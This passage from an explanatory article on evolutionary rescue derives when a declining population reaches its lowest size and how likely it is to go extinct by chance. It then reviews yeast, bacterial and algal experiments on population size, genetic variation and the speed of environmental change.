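The types are equally common at this trough only because the original type declines as fast as the adapted type grows. At any trough, the original type's losses, r times its number, equal the adapted type's gains, s − r times its number. The ratio of adapted to original individuals is therefore

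$$\frac{r}{s-r}.$$

If r is 0.001 and s is 0.02, the ratio of the adapted type to the original type is about 1 to 19 at the trough, so the population starts growing while 95% of its members still belong to the original type. If r is 0.015 and s is unchanged, the ratio is 3 to 1, so the adapted type already makes up 75% of the population when the total stops falling.

The ratio of adapted to original individuals also gives t_min without calculus. It grows at rate s whatever the value of r, because both types suffer the same decline and differ only by the advantage s. In the running example, the effective ratio starts at 50 to 10,000, or 1 to 200, and has to reach 1 to 1. At 2% per generation, a 200-fold increase takes 265 generations.

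### The trough when rescue depends on a new mutation

If no adapted copies are present at the start, the population has to wait for one that will establish. Orr and Unckless showed in 2008 that in rescued populations the waiting time is approximately exponential, with density re^(−rt). In the running example, it averages 100 generations.

A lineage that starts τ generations late is smaller by a factor of e^(−(s−r)τ) than one that was there from the beginning. Averaging this factor over all possible delays gives

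$$\int_0^\infty re^{-r\tau}e^{-(s-r)\tau}\,d\tau = \frac{r}{s}.$$

The average curve for new mutation is therefore the curve for standing variation with the second term multiplied by r/s. In the running example, r/s is one half, so the effective start falls from 50 copies to 25. Differentiating as before gives

$$t_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(2N_0s)}{s}, \qquad N_{\min} \approx \frac{N_0s}{s-r}\,(2N_0s)^{-r/s}.$$

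These are the earlier formulas with 2N0s in place of 2N0r. Since s must be greater than r, the trough is always later and deeper than with standing variation. In the running example, it comes at generation 300, with 1,000 individuals, half of them adapted. Waiting for a mutation delays the trough by only 35 generations on average, even though the mutation takes 100 generations to arrive. The delay is shorter than the wait because populations that got their mutation early have the largest adapted lineages and contribute most to the average.

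### What moves the trough

The table shows the results of changing one value in the running example at a time. For each trough, it lists the generation and the population size.

| Case | Trough with standing variation | Trough with new mutation | Return to N0 with new mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 265; 1,414 | 300; 1,000 | 599 |
| N0 raised to 100,000 | 380; 4,472 | 415; 3,162 | 829 |
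| r lowered to 0.005 | 230; 4,216 | 300; 2,981 | 473 |
| r raised to 0.015 | 285; 555 | 300; 447 | 979 |
| s lowered to 0.015 | 353; 877 | 380; 669 | 1,002 |
| s raised to 0.04 | 132; 3,545 | 167; 2,507 | 259 |

A population ten times larger reaches its trough only 115 generations later. The delay depends on the logarithm of N0 because a single adapted lineage grows exponentially relative to the original type. Doubling N0 halves the initial ratio of adapted to original individuals, so the ratio has to double one more time, which takes 35 generations. The larger population also falls proportionally further. With a new mutation, the trough is at 10% of the starting size when N0 = 10,000 and at about 3% when N0 = 100,000.

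More surprisingly, t_min does not depend on r when rescue comes from a new mutation. Orr and Unckless explain that two effects cancel. A faster decline (higher r) slows the growth of the adapted type, which delays the trough, but it also means that the rescuing mutation must arise sooner, before the parents that could produce it are gone. In rescued populations, the mutation arises after 200 generations on average with r = 0.005, and after 67 with r = 0.015. With standing variation, copies of the mutation are present from the start, so only the slower growth matters and a faster decline delays the trough.

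The cancellation depends on holding s constant, so that harsher conditions reduce the growth rates of both types. If the adapted type instead grows at 1% whatever the conditions, as in the model of Uecker and colleagues, s rises with r. The trough after a new mutation then comes earlier, at generation 249 when r = 0.015 compared with generation 380 when r = 0.005. As in the constant-s case, a faster decline also makes the trough deeper, with about 600 individuals at the higher r compared with 2,240 at the lower.

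The advantage s has the strongest effect on timing because it sets how fast the fitter type replaces the other. It also determines how long the population stays small. In the running example with a new mutation, the average curve stays below 2,000 individuals for about 260 generations, compared with about 510 when s = 0.015. *Genetic Signatures of Evolutionary Rescue by a Selective Sweep* examines the consequences for genetic diversity, which rescue reduces both around the selected gene and across the whole genome. For a given initial rate of decline, weaker selection causes a greater loss of diversity because the population stays small for longer.

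### The return to the original size

By the time the population is back at N0, few individuals of the original type are normally left. Ignoring them and setting the adapted type's number equal to N0 gives the return time. For standing variation it is

$$t_{\text{return}} \approx \frac{\ln[2N_0(s-r)]}{s-r},$$

and for new mutation

$$t_{\text{return}} \approx \frac{1}{s-r}\,\ln\left[\frac{2N_0s(s-r)}{r}\right].$$

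In the running example, these are 530 and 599 generations. The recovery after a new mutation takes as long as the decline because the two types' rates are equal and opposite. If the adapted type barely grows, the recovery takes much longer than the decline. With s = 0.015, the population takes 380 generations to reach its trough and another 620 to recover.

Cancer researchers use a similar shortcut. *Parameter Estimation from Single Patient, Single Time-Point Sequencing Data of Recurrent Tumors* (2024) defines recurrence as the time when drug-resistant cells alone reach the tumour's initial size. Counting all cells would give nearly the same time, because resistant cells very probably dominate by then. The approximation is slightly worse when the original type declines slowly. With r = 0.005 in the running example, about 940 original individuals remain at the calculated return time, so the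 total population passed 10,000 six or seven generations earlier.

Other assumptions are more serious. One is that the new environment can support as many individuals as the old one, though Orr and Unckless cite laboratory evidence that it sometimes can't. Another is that growth stays exponential until the population reaches its limit, then stops abruptly. If crowding slows growth gradually, the return takes longer, and the formula could be far off. Crowding affects the trough less because the population is smallest then, but in the early generations it can still hold the adapted type back.

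### How well the formulas match simulations

Orr and Unckless checked the curves against simulations of the kind they had used in 2008. For standing variation, they started with one adapted copy among 10,000 or 100,000 individuals, with r = 0.01 and s = 0.02. The corrected curve closely followed the average of the successful runs, but the simple sum fell far below that average. For new mutation, they used the running example's values and a second set with a larger population, a slower decline and rarer mutations. The predicted curves and trough times agreed well with the simulations.

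They also compared the predicted and observed ratios of adapted to original individuals at the trough, using s = 0.02 throughout. Each observed value comes from 100,000 successful runs, which take about five million attempts when 2% of single copies establish.

| r | Predicted ratio | N0 = 10,000, one copy | N0 = 100,000, one copy | N0 = 10,000, ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
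| 0.005 | 0.333 | 0.316 | 0.347 | 0.331 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.923 | 1.05 | 0.951 |

The largest error is about 8%. The ratio changes little between one and ten starting copies, or between the two population sizes, and in theory it should not change at all. The simulations show that the approximations are sound. They don't test whether real populations follow the model, because they share its main assumptions, including a single sudden change and growth without crowding.

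### Individual populations and the average

The formulas give the lowest point of an average curve. Individual populations reach their minima at different times and sizes. The average of those minima must be lower than the minimum of the average curve, because when that curve reaches its lowest point, most populations have either not yet reached their own minimum or already passed it.

The differences between populations are large. Among lineages that have escaped loss, the number of members approximately follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Orr and Unckless treat the original type as shrinking predictably, so that nearly all the variation in total size comes from the adapted type. For rescue by standing variation, this gives

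$$\text{SD}[N_t] \approx \frac{e^{(s-r)t}}{2(s-r)}.$$

At generation 265 in the running example, the adapted type averages 707 individuals with a standard deviation of about 707. The approximation matched simulations well except in the early generations. For new mutation, multiplying the standard deviation by r/s as well reportedly gives good agreement, although the mutation's varying arrival time should widen the spread somewhat further.

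The exponential distribution gives an estimate of the troughs in individual populations. If each surviving lineage keeps the head start or delay it acquired early on and then grows at a steady 1%, the minimum in the running example with standing variation averages about 1,250 individuals and comes at generation 294 on average. The average curve has its minimum of 1,414 at generation 265. One rescued population in ten has a trough below about 460 individuals, which comes after generation 377. Another one in ten never falls below about 2,150 and starts to recover before generation 223. Late troughs are deep because the original type keeps shrinking while a slow-starting lineage catches up.

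When rescue depends on a new mutation, the waiting time for that mutation also varies, which adds to these differences. The same calculation gives an average minimum of about 840 individuals at about generation 345, compared with 1,000 at generation 300 for the average curve. Orr and Unckless argue from their simulations that the average curve is still a fair guide to a typical rescued population. But many rescued populations become smaller than the curve suggests, which affects their risk of extinction by chance.

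### When many lineages contribute

The curve for new mutation also assumes that a single lineage saves the population. Wilson and colleagues found that when rescue is likely, several lineages often contribute. The adapted type is then more numerous than the formula predicts, so the trough is earlier and shallower.

New mutation produces an average of (N0u/s)e^((s−r)t) adapted individuals across all populations, including those that die out. To find the size of the error, we again divide by the probability of rescue, which gives the average for the rescued populations. In the running example, this only slightly raises the effective start, from 25 copies to 27.6, and the trough, from 1,000 individuals to about 1,050. If mutations were ten times more common, the chance of rescue would be 86%, and the trough would have about 1,520 individuals instead of 1,000.

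Large tumours are an extreme case. Foo and Leder (2013), in *Dynamics of cancer recurrence*, analysed a population of drug-sensitive cells so large that it produces many resistant mutants before it dies out, which makes escape practically certain. They studied the "turnaround time", when the total number of cells is at its minimum, and the "crossover time", when resistant cells first equal sensitive ones in number. In the notation used here, and for a small mutation rate, their results are

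$$t_{\text{turnaround}} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln\left[\frac{rs}{(s-r)u}\right], \qquad t_{\text{crossover}} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u}\right).$$

In a huge population, the timing of the trough depends on the mutation rate but not on the starting size, N0, which is the reverse of Orr and Unckless's result. Doubling N0 doubles the number of resistant lineages as well as the number of sensitive cells, so the resistant cells take no longer to match the sensitive ones. When a single lineage saves the population, doubling N0 increases only the number of sensitive cells, so the lineage takes longer to match them.

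With a billion starting cells and the running example's rates, the turnaround comes at generation 380, with about 45 million cells left. The single-lineage formula gives generation 875 and about 316,000 cells, because it leaves out the other 20,000 or so lineages that establish. Individual populations also differ less, since random differences among so many lineages average out. Foo and Leder prove that as the starting population grows, the gap between when an individual run reaches its trough and when the average curve does shrinks relative to the time the original type takes to die out. Their simulations with 100,000 starting cells already agreed well with the theory for the large-population limit.

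Foo and Leder applied the theory to a lung tumour of a billion cells treated with erlotinib, using growth and death rates measured in cell cultures. Higher concentrations moved the turnaround, when the tumour starts growing again, closer to when the last sensitive cell dies. But even at 10 micromolar, about three times the concentration that the approved dose produces in the blood, the turnaround usually came well before the sensitive cells were gone. Foo and Leder suggest that doctors could use an observed turnaround to estimate when no sensitive cells will be left, after which there would be no reason to continue the drug.

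## When does chance extinction strike?

A rescued population is smallest at the trough, and small populations die out by chance more easily than large ones. In some models the trough is the moment of greatest danger, and diagrams of evolutionary rescue often shade it that way. In the running example the danger is greatest earlier, because chance has already determined the outcome in nearly every population by the time it reaches the trough.

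### The case for the trough

The idea comes from Gomulkiewicz and Holt's *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* In their main model, many genes influence one trait, whereas Orr and Unckless considered a single rare variant. An individual's fitness depends on how far its trait value is from the best value for the new conditions, and the whole population adapts as its average shifts towards that optimum.

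Holt and Gomulkiewicz, in *Conservation Implications of Niche Conservatism and Evolution in Heterogeneous Environments*, set out the steps. Just after the change, the average trait value is a distance δ₀ from the optimum. The mean absolute fitness in generation t is

$$W_t = \hat{W}\exp\left[-\frac{\delta_t^2}{2(V_P+\omega)}\right],$$

where Ŵ is the fitness of a population whose average is exactly right, V_P is the variance of the trait among individuals, and ω is larger when deviations cost less. Selection closes part of the gap each generation:

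$$\delta_{t+1} = \kappa\,\delta_t, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{h^2V_P}{V_P+\omega}$$

Here h² is the trait's heritability, which measures how faithfully parents pass on their trait values. If it is zero, κ is 1, the gap never closes and the population dies out. Multiplying the fitnesses of successive generations gives the population size:

$$N_t = N_0\,\hat{W}^t\exp\left[-\frac{\delta_0^2\,(1-\kappa^{2t})}{2(V_P+\omega)(1-\kappa^2)}\right]$$

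This also traces a U. Fitness starts below 1 and rises as the gap closes, and the population stops shrinking when fitness reaches 1.

The curve never reaches zero as long as heritability is positive, so the model cannot produce extinction. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore added a critical population size, below which they assumed that chance variation in births and deaths would probably drive the population extinct. They then asked whether the curve falls below that size, and for how long.

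Peniston, Barfield and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental fluctuations can promote evolutionary rescue in high-extinction-risk scenarios*, set the threshold for chance extinction at 100 individuals. In their example, a perfectly adapted population grows by 14% per generation, and selection closes 4.5% of the remaining distance to the new optimum each generation. The table shows the results of the formula above for their settings, then for changes to one input at a time. The shift is the distance to the new optimum, in standard deviations of the trait.

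| Case | Trough (generation) | Smallest size | Generations below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N0 = 10,000, shift 3.8, heritability 0.5 | 18 | 279 | none |
| N0 lowered to 2,500 | 18 | 70 | 11 to 26 |
| Shift raised to 4.3 | 20 | 50 | 12 to 32 |
| Heritability lowered to 0.25 | 35 | 9 | 13 to 69 |

Starting size only scales the curve, so a population that starts a quarter as large has a trough a quarter as large in the same generation. A bigger environmental shift lowers fitness in the first generations and means the population has further to adapt. Of these changes, halving the heritability reduces the population most, because fitness stays below 1 for about twice as long and the losses compound.

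These results are sensible, but they cannot show that danger peaks at the trough, because the model assumes it. The critical size of 100 does not come from the equations. Barfield and Holt, in *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, describe the critical size as heuristic, as do Peniston and colleagues. If it were 50, the population with the larger shift would have stayed just above it. If it were 300, even the safest population in the table would count as endangered.

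Holt and Gomulkiewicz simulated populations individual by individual, with random mating, mutation and survival, to observe extinctions directly. Small populations and badly maladapted ones usually died out within 1,000 generations, and a large starting size gave little protection against a very severe change. These results confirmed which populations are at risk, but Holt and Gomulkiewicz did not test whether the risk was concentrated at the low point of the curve.

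### Adapted lineages are lost young

When rescue depends on a single rare variant, total population size is a poor guide to extinction risk. In the running example, the population has about 1,000 members at generation 300, half of them of the original type. The original type will die out whether or not the population is rescued. After generation 300, it will produce only 0.5 new adapted copies on average, which adds about 1% to the chance of rescue. The population's survival therefore depends almost entirely on the adapted lineages it already has.

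An adapted lineage is most likely to be lost by chance when it has just arisen. The branching process behind Haldane's formula gives the chance that a lineage survives to a given age and the chance that one that does will later be lost. The table gives both probabilities for the running example.

| Age of lineage (generations) | Lineages still alive | Chance that a living lineage is later lost |
|---|---|---|
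| 1 | 64% | 97% |
| 10 | 17% | 88% |
| 50 | 5% | 60% |
| 100 | 3% | 36% |
| 200 | 2.3% | 13% |
| 300 | 2.1% | 5% |

Five out of six lineages go extinct within ten generations. After these early losses, the chance that a surviving lineage will still go extinct is about e^(−(s−r)t), where t is its age in generations. Here s − r = 0.01, so this chance falls by 1% per generation.

Most of these losses happen before the trough because most adapted copies arise before it. The original type produces ten copies on average. Of these, 9.5 have arisen by generation 300, and about nine of those lineages have already died out. The mutations that succeed also arise early. Their arrival times have density re^(−rt), so 95% of them have arisen by generation 300.

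The average rescued population then contains 500 adapted individuals. If each has a 2% chance of founding a lasting line, the chance that all of them fail is

$$0.98^{500} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 4 in 100,000. This figure and the others in this comparison are calculations from the formulas. Orr and Unckless did not report them.

The calculation holds for exactly 500 adapted individuals, but 500 is an average with a wide spread. A population with only 50 adapted members at generation 300 would lose them all 36% of the time. The average also covers only populations that went on to recover. Among all populations with any adapted individuals at generation 300, about one in four would lose them, because some have only a small, recent lineage. The remaining risk in the trough therefore falls on populations whose adapted lineage is still small, and these can't be identified from total population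 size.

By contrast, the trough is a dangerous time for a small population that declines quickly. With N0 = 100, r = 0.05 and s = 0.1, the formulas for new mutation put the trough at generation 30, with about 45 individuals. About 22 of these are adapted, and each has a 10% chance of founding a lasting line, so all 22 would fail about one time in ten. Here too, there is wide variation around the average, and a lineage that arose at the start and is still alive at generation 30 has about a one in five chance of being lost later. Only 78% of the successful mutations have arisen by then, compared with 95% in the running example.

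### The last death comes long after the decisive loss

A population without an established adapted lineage eventually goes extinct. In the running example, almost none of the populations that depend on the original type alone go extinct by generation 300. Half are extinct by about generation 570, and nine out of ten go extinct between generations 420 and 830. The original type's average size stays above one until generation 920 because a few unusually long-lived populations keep the average up.

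The time of extinction depends on whether one counts the loss of the adapted lineages or the death of the last individual. The loss of the adapted lineages usually decides the outcome, and most of them die out within a few generations of arising. The last individual typically dies hundreds of generations later. Rescued populations reach their lowest size between these two times.

In *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population*, Gomulkiewicz, Krone and Remien found that when new mutations fail to rescue a population, they also do little to change how long it takes to die out. Abrupt environmental changes that affect every genotype can have a larger effect on that time.

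Simulations of traits with many genes show a similar delay between the cause of extinction and extinction itself, but on a much shorter timescale. Barfield and Holt let each population settle for 1,000 generations, then suddenly moved the optimum and recorded when populations went extinct. None went extinct in the first few generations, because even badly adapted populations took time to shrink. A burst of extinctions followed. In every combination of settings they tried, more than half of the extinctions had occurred by generation 15 and more than 90% by generation 23. None occurred after generation 120, although the simulations ran for 1,000 generations.

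The burst supports Gomulkiewicz and Holt's view that low numbers cause extinction. But another of Barfield and Holt's experiments shows that a population's chance of survival also depended heavily on its genes when the decline began. They saved the genetic make-up of 100 populations at the moment of change and started 100 new runs from each. The population survived in 44% of all runs, but survival rates ranged from 3% to 98% depending on the starting population. If the starting genes had made no difference, nearly all the rates would have been close to 44%.

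Populations were more likely to survive if they began with more individuals far out in the direction of the new optimum. A measure of that tail before the decline, the genetic average plus two standard deviations, accounted for 68% of the variation in survival. Chance during the decline still mattered, since some runs survived and others failed from each of the 100 starting points.

### Accidents, bad years and inbreeding

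Small populations are at risk for several reasons, not all of which depend on population size in the same way. *Evolutionary rescue under demographic and environmental stochasticity* (Xu, Servedio and Vision, 2023) separates demographic stochasticity, which is the luck of individual births and deaths, from environmental stochasticity, which is random change over time in the growth rate that all members share. In the paper's model, stronger selection after the environment changed reduced survival sharply under demographic stochasticity but more gradually under environmental stochasticity.

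Chance differences in how many successors individuals leave average out in a large population. If those numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the growth of a population of N individuals varies by about 1/√N from one generation to the next. That is 3% for 1,000 individuals, 10% for 100 and 20% for 25. Good and bad years affect all individuals at once, so their proportional effect is the same in a population of any size. If they typically shift growth by 10%, they cause more variation than these chance differences in any population above about 100.

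The figure of 4 in 100,000 applies to constant conditions, with the fates of the 500 adapted individuals independent of one another. If a run of bad years begins at the trough and lowers the adapted type's fitness from 1.01 to 0.9 for 20 generations, the 500 individuals shrink to about 60 on average, and the chance of losing the adapted type rises to about one in three.

Variable conditions can also help a population survive a harsh change. Peniston and colleagues let the optimum fluctuate after its initial jump, so that good and bad years tended to come in runs. When the jump was harsh enough to doom a population in constant conditions, the fluctuations raised its chance of survival, because a lucky run of good years sometimes slowed the decline long enough for the population to adapt. This benefit was small when each year was independent of the last, and disappeared when the fluctuations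 were extreme. Fluctuations made extinction more likely if the jump was mild enough for a population to survive in constant conditions.

Good years mattered most while the population was still declining. In the harsh case, with a shift of 4.3 and a starting size of 10,000, 80% of populations went extinct, so always predicting extinction would have been right 80% of the time. Knowing the average conditions over the first 20 generations raised the accuracy to 96%. Knowing those of generations 21 to 40 raised it only to 82%, and knowing those of generations 41 to 60 did not raise it at all. In constant conditions, the formula above puts this population's trough at generation 20.

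This result is partly due to the critical population size, because Peniston and colleagues counted a population as extinct as soon as it fell below 100. But they found the same general effect of fluctuations in a model without this threshold, in which 100 individuals with a fitness of about 0.8 could be rescued by a single mutation that raised fitness to about 2. Variation in birth rates increased the average number of births before extinction, and so the number of mutants, but hardly changed a mutant lineage's chance of survival. Peniston and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a lineage usually dies out or grows within a few generations, too soon for a long run of good or bad years to affect it. The extra births made rescue more likely when mutations were rare. When mutations were common, rescue was probable anyway, and the main effect of variation was that an early run of bad years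 could wipe out the potential parents of mutants.

Inbreeding is a slower danger. *Genetics and extinction* (Frankham, 2005) describes inbreeding and the loss of genetic diversity as unavoidable in small or declining populations. A randomly mating population of 50 loses about 1% of its genetic variation per generation by chance, or 18% over 20 generations. A population of 1,000 would take 400 generations to lose as much. The damage therefore depends on both how small the population gets and how long it stays small, and much of it may appear only after numbers have begun to recover.

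When many genes affect a trait, losing variation also slows adaptation, which keeps the population small for longer, so it loses even more variation. Conservation biologists call this kind of feedback an extinction vortex. Barfield and Holt added it to Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model by making heritability fall with population size. A population that started with 1,000 individuals recovered if heritability had halved by the time the population fell to 60, but declined towards zero if heritability had halved by 70. A population that started with 700 individuals failed even when heritability halved at 60. Mean fitness kept rising in the failing populations, but ever more slowly, and never reached 1.

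Barfield and Holt's individual-based simulations suggest that this version exaggerates the problem. Heritability started at about 0.07 and rose as the population shrank, probably because gene variants that had been rare under the old conditions became useful and more common. In the surviving populations, it began to fall only around the time of the trough. The populations that died out stayed small for longer, and their heritability eventually dropped below its starting value. When they raised the mutation rate tenfold, heritability started at 0.26 and rose only slightly before it fell. Loss of variation can contribute to a failed rescue, but it lags behind the decline in population size.

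### Populations that need a minimum size

Some populations shrink because they are small, even without bad luck. Individuals may fail to find mates, or may depend on tasks that take many of them to perform. Ecologists call a fall in growth per head at low numbers an Allee effect. If the effect is strong, even an adapted population declines once it falls below a certain size. This threshold is also called the critical population size, but in Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model that term only marks the size below which chance extinction becomes likely, and falling below it does not change how fast individuals multiply.

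Goldberg and Friedman (2021), in *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, modelled such a population. Their motivating example was bacteria that survive an antibiotic by jointly secreting an enzyme that breaks it down. Above the threshold, the cells secrete enough enzyme to protect the population from the drug. A further stress, such as a rise in temperature, then increases the death rate until the original type can no longer replace itself. An adapted mutant can grow despite the stress, but only while the total number of cells, including both mutants and originals, exceeds the threshold.

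The mutants therefore need the doomed original type to keep the population above the threshold until they are numerous enough to do it alone. A rescuing mutation can arise only within a limited window. Goldberg and Friedman calculate its length as the time the original type takes to fall to the threshold, minus the time the mutants need to become numerous enough. In simulations, the share of populations that survived closely matched the chance that a mutation arises within this window.

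If the threshold is high enough, there is no window. Even a mutation that arises the moment the stress begins is too late, and the population cannot survive at any mutation rate unless adapted cells were common beforehand. Cooperation also has to bring a large benefit to make up for a shorter window. With a high threshold, cooperating populations had to grow up to twice as fast as non-cooperating ones to have the same chance of rescue.

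A threshold of 1,000 individuals would have a similar effect in the running example. Even with the average head start of 50 copies, a successful lineage must arise by about generation 69 to keep the total from falling below 1,000. Only half of the mutations that would otherwise succeed arise by then, so the chance of rescue drops from 18% to about 10%. With a threshold above 1,414, even a lineage present from the start would need better-than-average luck. This calculation is rough because it gives every lineage the same head start.

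In Goldberg and Friedman's model, mutations arise at random, but each mutant lineage then grows predictably, so none disappears by chance in its first generations. Including those losses would lower the probability of rescue further.

Dependence on others can also shorten the window for rescue. When two species need each other, both have to adapt, and if they also compete for food, the one that adapts first speeds up its partner's decline. Cheaters, which benefit from the shared enzyme without producing it, shorten the window even more. They keep the number of cooperators close to the threshold before the stress begins, which leaves hardly any time for a rescuing mutation. With cheaters present, rescue occurred in the simulations only when cooperators had an extreme advantage at low numbers and the cheaters failed to adapt.

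### Where each account holds

For rescue by a single new mutation in steady conditions, the formulas give a simple test of whether the trough is dangerous. Multiplying the average number of adapted individuals at the trough by each one's chance of founding a lasting line gives

$$\frac{r}{s}\,(2N_0s)^{1-r/s},$$

and the chance that an adapted group of average size is lost from there is about e raised to minus this number. The exponent is 10 in the running example and 2.2 in the population of 100. If the adapted type grows as fast as the original type declines, the risk falls below 1% once N0 times s exceeds about 42. That takes 2,100 individuals when s is 0.02, but only 420 when s is 0.1.

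Above that size, adapted lineages are most at risk of chance extinction in their early generations, and the danger has usually passed by the time the population reaches its trough. Below that size, the adapted group may still be small enough at the trough to die out by chance. A larger population also faces this risk if its adapted type barely grows. If r is 0.015 in the running example, the average trough contains about 335 adapted individuals, but each has a 1% chance of founding a lasting line, so the risk of losing them all is about 3%.

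Gomulkiewicz and Holt's account fits best when many genes contribute to adaptation, because then there is no separate adapted lineage to lose, and the whole population has to survive the period of low numbers. Bad years can make this trough dangerous under either kind of adaptation, even for populations that pass the test above. With a strong Allee effect, the depth of the trough determines whether the population survives, but that depth depends largely on how early the adapted type began to grow.

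## What have experiments shown?

Experimenters have mostly tested the theory by exposing many small populations to a lethal change and counting how many recover, then altering one condition and counting again. Measuring the trough is harder because it takes repeated counts during the decline. To observe the loss of a young adapted lineage, they would have to notice a few individuals disappearing among thousands or billions. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014) note in *Evolutionary rescue: linking theory for conservation and medicine* that many laboratory studies follow adaptation, but fewer let the original type decline and populations die out.

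### Population size

In *Evolutionary rescue can prevent extinction following environmental change*, Bell and Gonzalez (2009) exposed hundreds of yeast populations to salt concentrations that normally kill them. They varied the starting population size and estimated how common the rescuing mutations were. The surviving populations shrank and then recovered, following a U-shaped trajectory. Recovery could take less than 25 generations, compared with about 600 in the running example. For a population that starts at 10,000 to recover in 25 generations, the adapted type would have to grow by about 40% per generation.

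Survival rose with starting size, and Bell and Gonzalez report a clear threshold. A population had to be large enough to contain resistant cells and to withstand chance extinction. The rescue formula can produce an apparent threshold by itself, so this result doesn't mean that the yeast had a critical population size in the sense of the previous section. With the other values from the running example, populations of 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 have about a 10%, 63% and nearly 100% chance of rescue. The curve is smooth, but in a series of tenfold dilutions most of the change would fall within two steps.

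Ramsayer and colleagues also found a large effect of size in their second experiment with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They added streptomycin to cultures of 0.2 millilitres, which held 0.4 to 1 billion cells, and of 1.5 millilitres, which held 3 to 7.5 billion. Only 3 of the 47 small cultures survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones. (The paper also gives a total of 29 survivors, one more than these counts add up to.)

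These bacterial cultures probably contained resistant cells before the antibiotic was added. To study new mutations alone, Samani and Bell started yeast populations from single clones in vessels of different sizes and raised the salt concentration step by step. Bell reports that larger populations evolved faster growth at a concentration that almost completely stopped the ancestor from growing. They had produced more mutations, and also mutations with larger effects. The simple formula includes only the greater number of mutations, because it gives every adapted copy the same s. If a large population also produces better mutations, its chance of rescue is higher than the formula predicts from its size.

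According to the rescue formula, a higher mutation rate should help as much as a larger population, but few experimenters have tested this directly. Bell describes one clear result, in which a normal strain of *Escherichia coli* always died at concentrations of the antibiotic cefotaxime that two strains with defective DNA repair could survive. Such defects can raise the mutation rate up to a thousandfold. An earlier comparison, in two species of bacteria, did not show whether mutation rate affects survival because nearly all the populations survived.

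### Fitting the formula to the data

In *The probability of evolutionary rescue*, Martin, Aguilée and colleagues (2013) compared the theory with data from yeast and *P. fluorescens*. They first extended Orr and Unckless's 2008 model to include features of microbial populations such as overlapping generations, bottlenecks and mutations that differ in their effects. They report that the model agrees qualitatively with the observed patterns, and show how to estimate the rate of rescue per individual by fitting the model to such data.

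A good fit to survival counts is weaker evidence for the formula than a correct prediction of them. The formula combines the mutation rate, the rate of decline and the growth rate of the adapted type into a single number, the expected number of establishing lineages per starting individual. Fitting estimates that number but not its components, because common mutants with a low chance of establishing would produce the same curve as rare mutants with a high chance. To test the whole formula, a researcher would have to measure the mutation and growth rates separately and calculate the chance of rescue from them before counting the survivors. Martin and colleagues call for more quantitative tests.

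The published counts for the bacterial cultures can be used to check the effect of population size. If 25 of 48 large cultures survived, the formula implies an average of 0.74 establishing lineages per culture, or one for every 4 to 10 billion cells. The large cultures had 7.5 times the volume of the small ones, so the small ones should have averaged about 0.1 lineages. About 9% of the small cultures, or four of the 47, should then have survived, and three did. This test is rough because so few small cultures survived, and it does not explain why one cell in several billion founds a lasting lineage.

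### Genetic variation

In their first experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues varied genetic diversity while keeping the culture volume constant. They grew eight populations separately for about 100 generations and then pooled them. They started some test populations from this mixture and others from single clones taken from it. Between 60 and 80% of the mixed populations survived, compared with 40% of the clonal ones.

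The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is smaller than the simplest version predicts. By the rescue formula, these survival rates correspond to about 0.5 establishing lineages per clonal population and 0.9 to 1.6 per mixed population, a two- to threefold difference. But the mixed populations contained on average over ten times as many resistant cells. If all resistant cells had the same chance of establishing, over 99% of the mixed populations should have survived. Part of the shortfall may come from an uneven distribution of resistant cells, since a few populations with very many would raise the average much more than they would raise survival. The resistant cells in the mixed populations may also have been less likely to establish. The survival counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

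Sexual reproduction and crossing can also supply variation by combining genes from different parents. In *Hybridization facilitates evolutionary rescue* (2014), hybrids between yeast species adapted to more degraded environments than crosses within a species did, and survived far more often than their ancestors. Bell reports similar results for the green alga *Chlamydomonas*. As salt concentrations rose, the few populations that survived at the highest level all came from the only treatment that combined several founding clones with sexual reproduction. In the dark, where the alga has to live on acetate, long-term asexual lines almost always died out, while most populations from outcrossed sexual stock survived.

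### Harsh, sudden and gradual change

Higher doses of streptomycin had no detectable effect on survival in either experiment by Ramsayer and colleagues. The doses ranged from 50 to 200 micrograms per millilitre in one and from 30 to 100 in the other. This result fits rescue by standing variation if the drug hardly affects the resistant cells. It doesn't test the theory's prediction that a faster decline makes rescue by new mutations less likely.

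The speed of change had a much stronger effect in an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, which Bell describes. They exposed 1,255 populations of *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin, increasing the dose suddenly, moderately or gradually. Very few populations survived the sudden increase, most survived the gradual one, and survival under the moderate one was in between.

The mutations in the survivors help explain the difference. After a sudden increase, the rare survivors each had a single mutation in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that rifampicin blocks. After a gradual increase, resistance usually involved two or more mutations. The first spread because it protected cells at low doses, and later ones extended that protection to higher doses. The researchers reconstructed the combinations and found that some highly resistant types could evolve only if the mutations came in a particular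 order. This is direct evidence for rescue in several steps, although the intermediate types in this experiment could grow at the doses where they arose. Intermediates that decline, as in Osmond and colleagues' theory, remain harder to observe.

Gonzalez and Bell tested whether earlier exposure helps a population survive a later shock. They kept two yeast species at various sublethal salt concentrations for eight growth cycles, then moved them to a lethal one. According to Bell, exposure to the higher sublethal concentrations made rescue more frequent in baker's yeast but not in its wild relative, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. Exposure to an unrelated stress can be harmful at first. Yeast populations that had survived starvation were more likely than unstressed ones to die out immediately under a new stress, but those that survived this stage were more likely to be rescued later.

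Movement between populations also spreads resistance. Bell and Gonzalez grew yeast in small wells on plates with a gradient of salt. According to McGill University, a robot tracked over 2,000 yeast populations for the experiment. Bell reports that when 5% of the cells moved between wells each growth cycle, rescue at the edge of the yeast's range was about twice as frequent as when the wells were isolated.

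The choice of stress affects all these survival rates. Populations survive a mild stress without adapting and die out under an extreme one even if they could have adapted to a milder one. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* notes that, in theory, rescue by new mutations is possible only in a fairly narrow range between the two. An experiment has to use a stress within that range to compare treatments usefully, so the share of populations rescued is a poor estimate of how often rescue happens elsewhere.

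### Flour beetles

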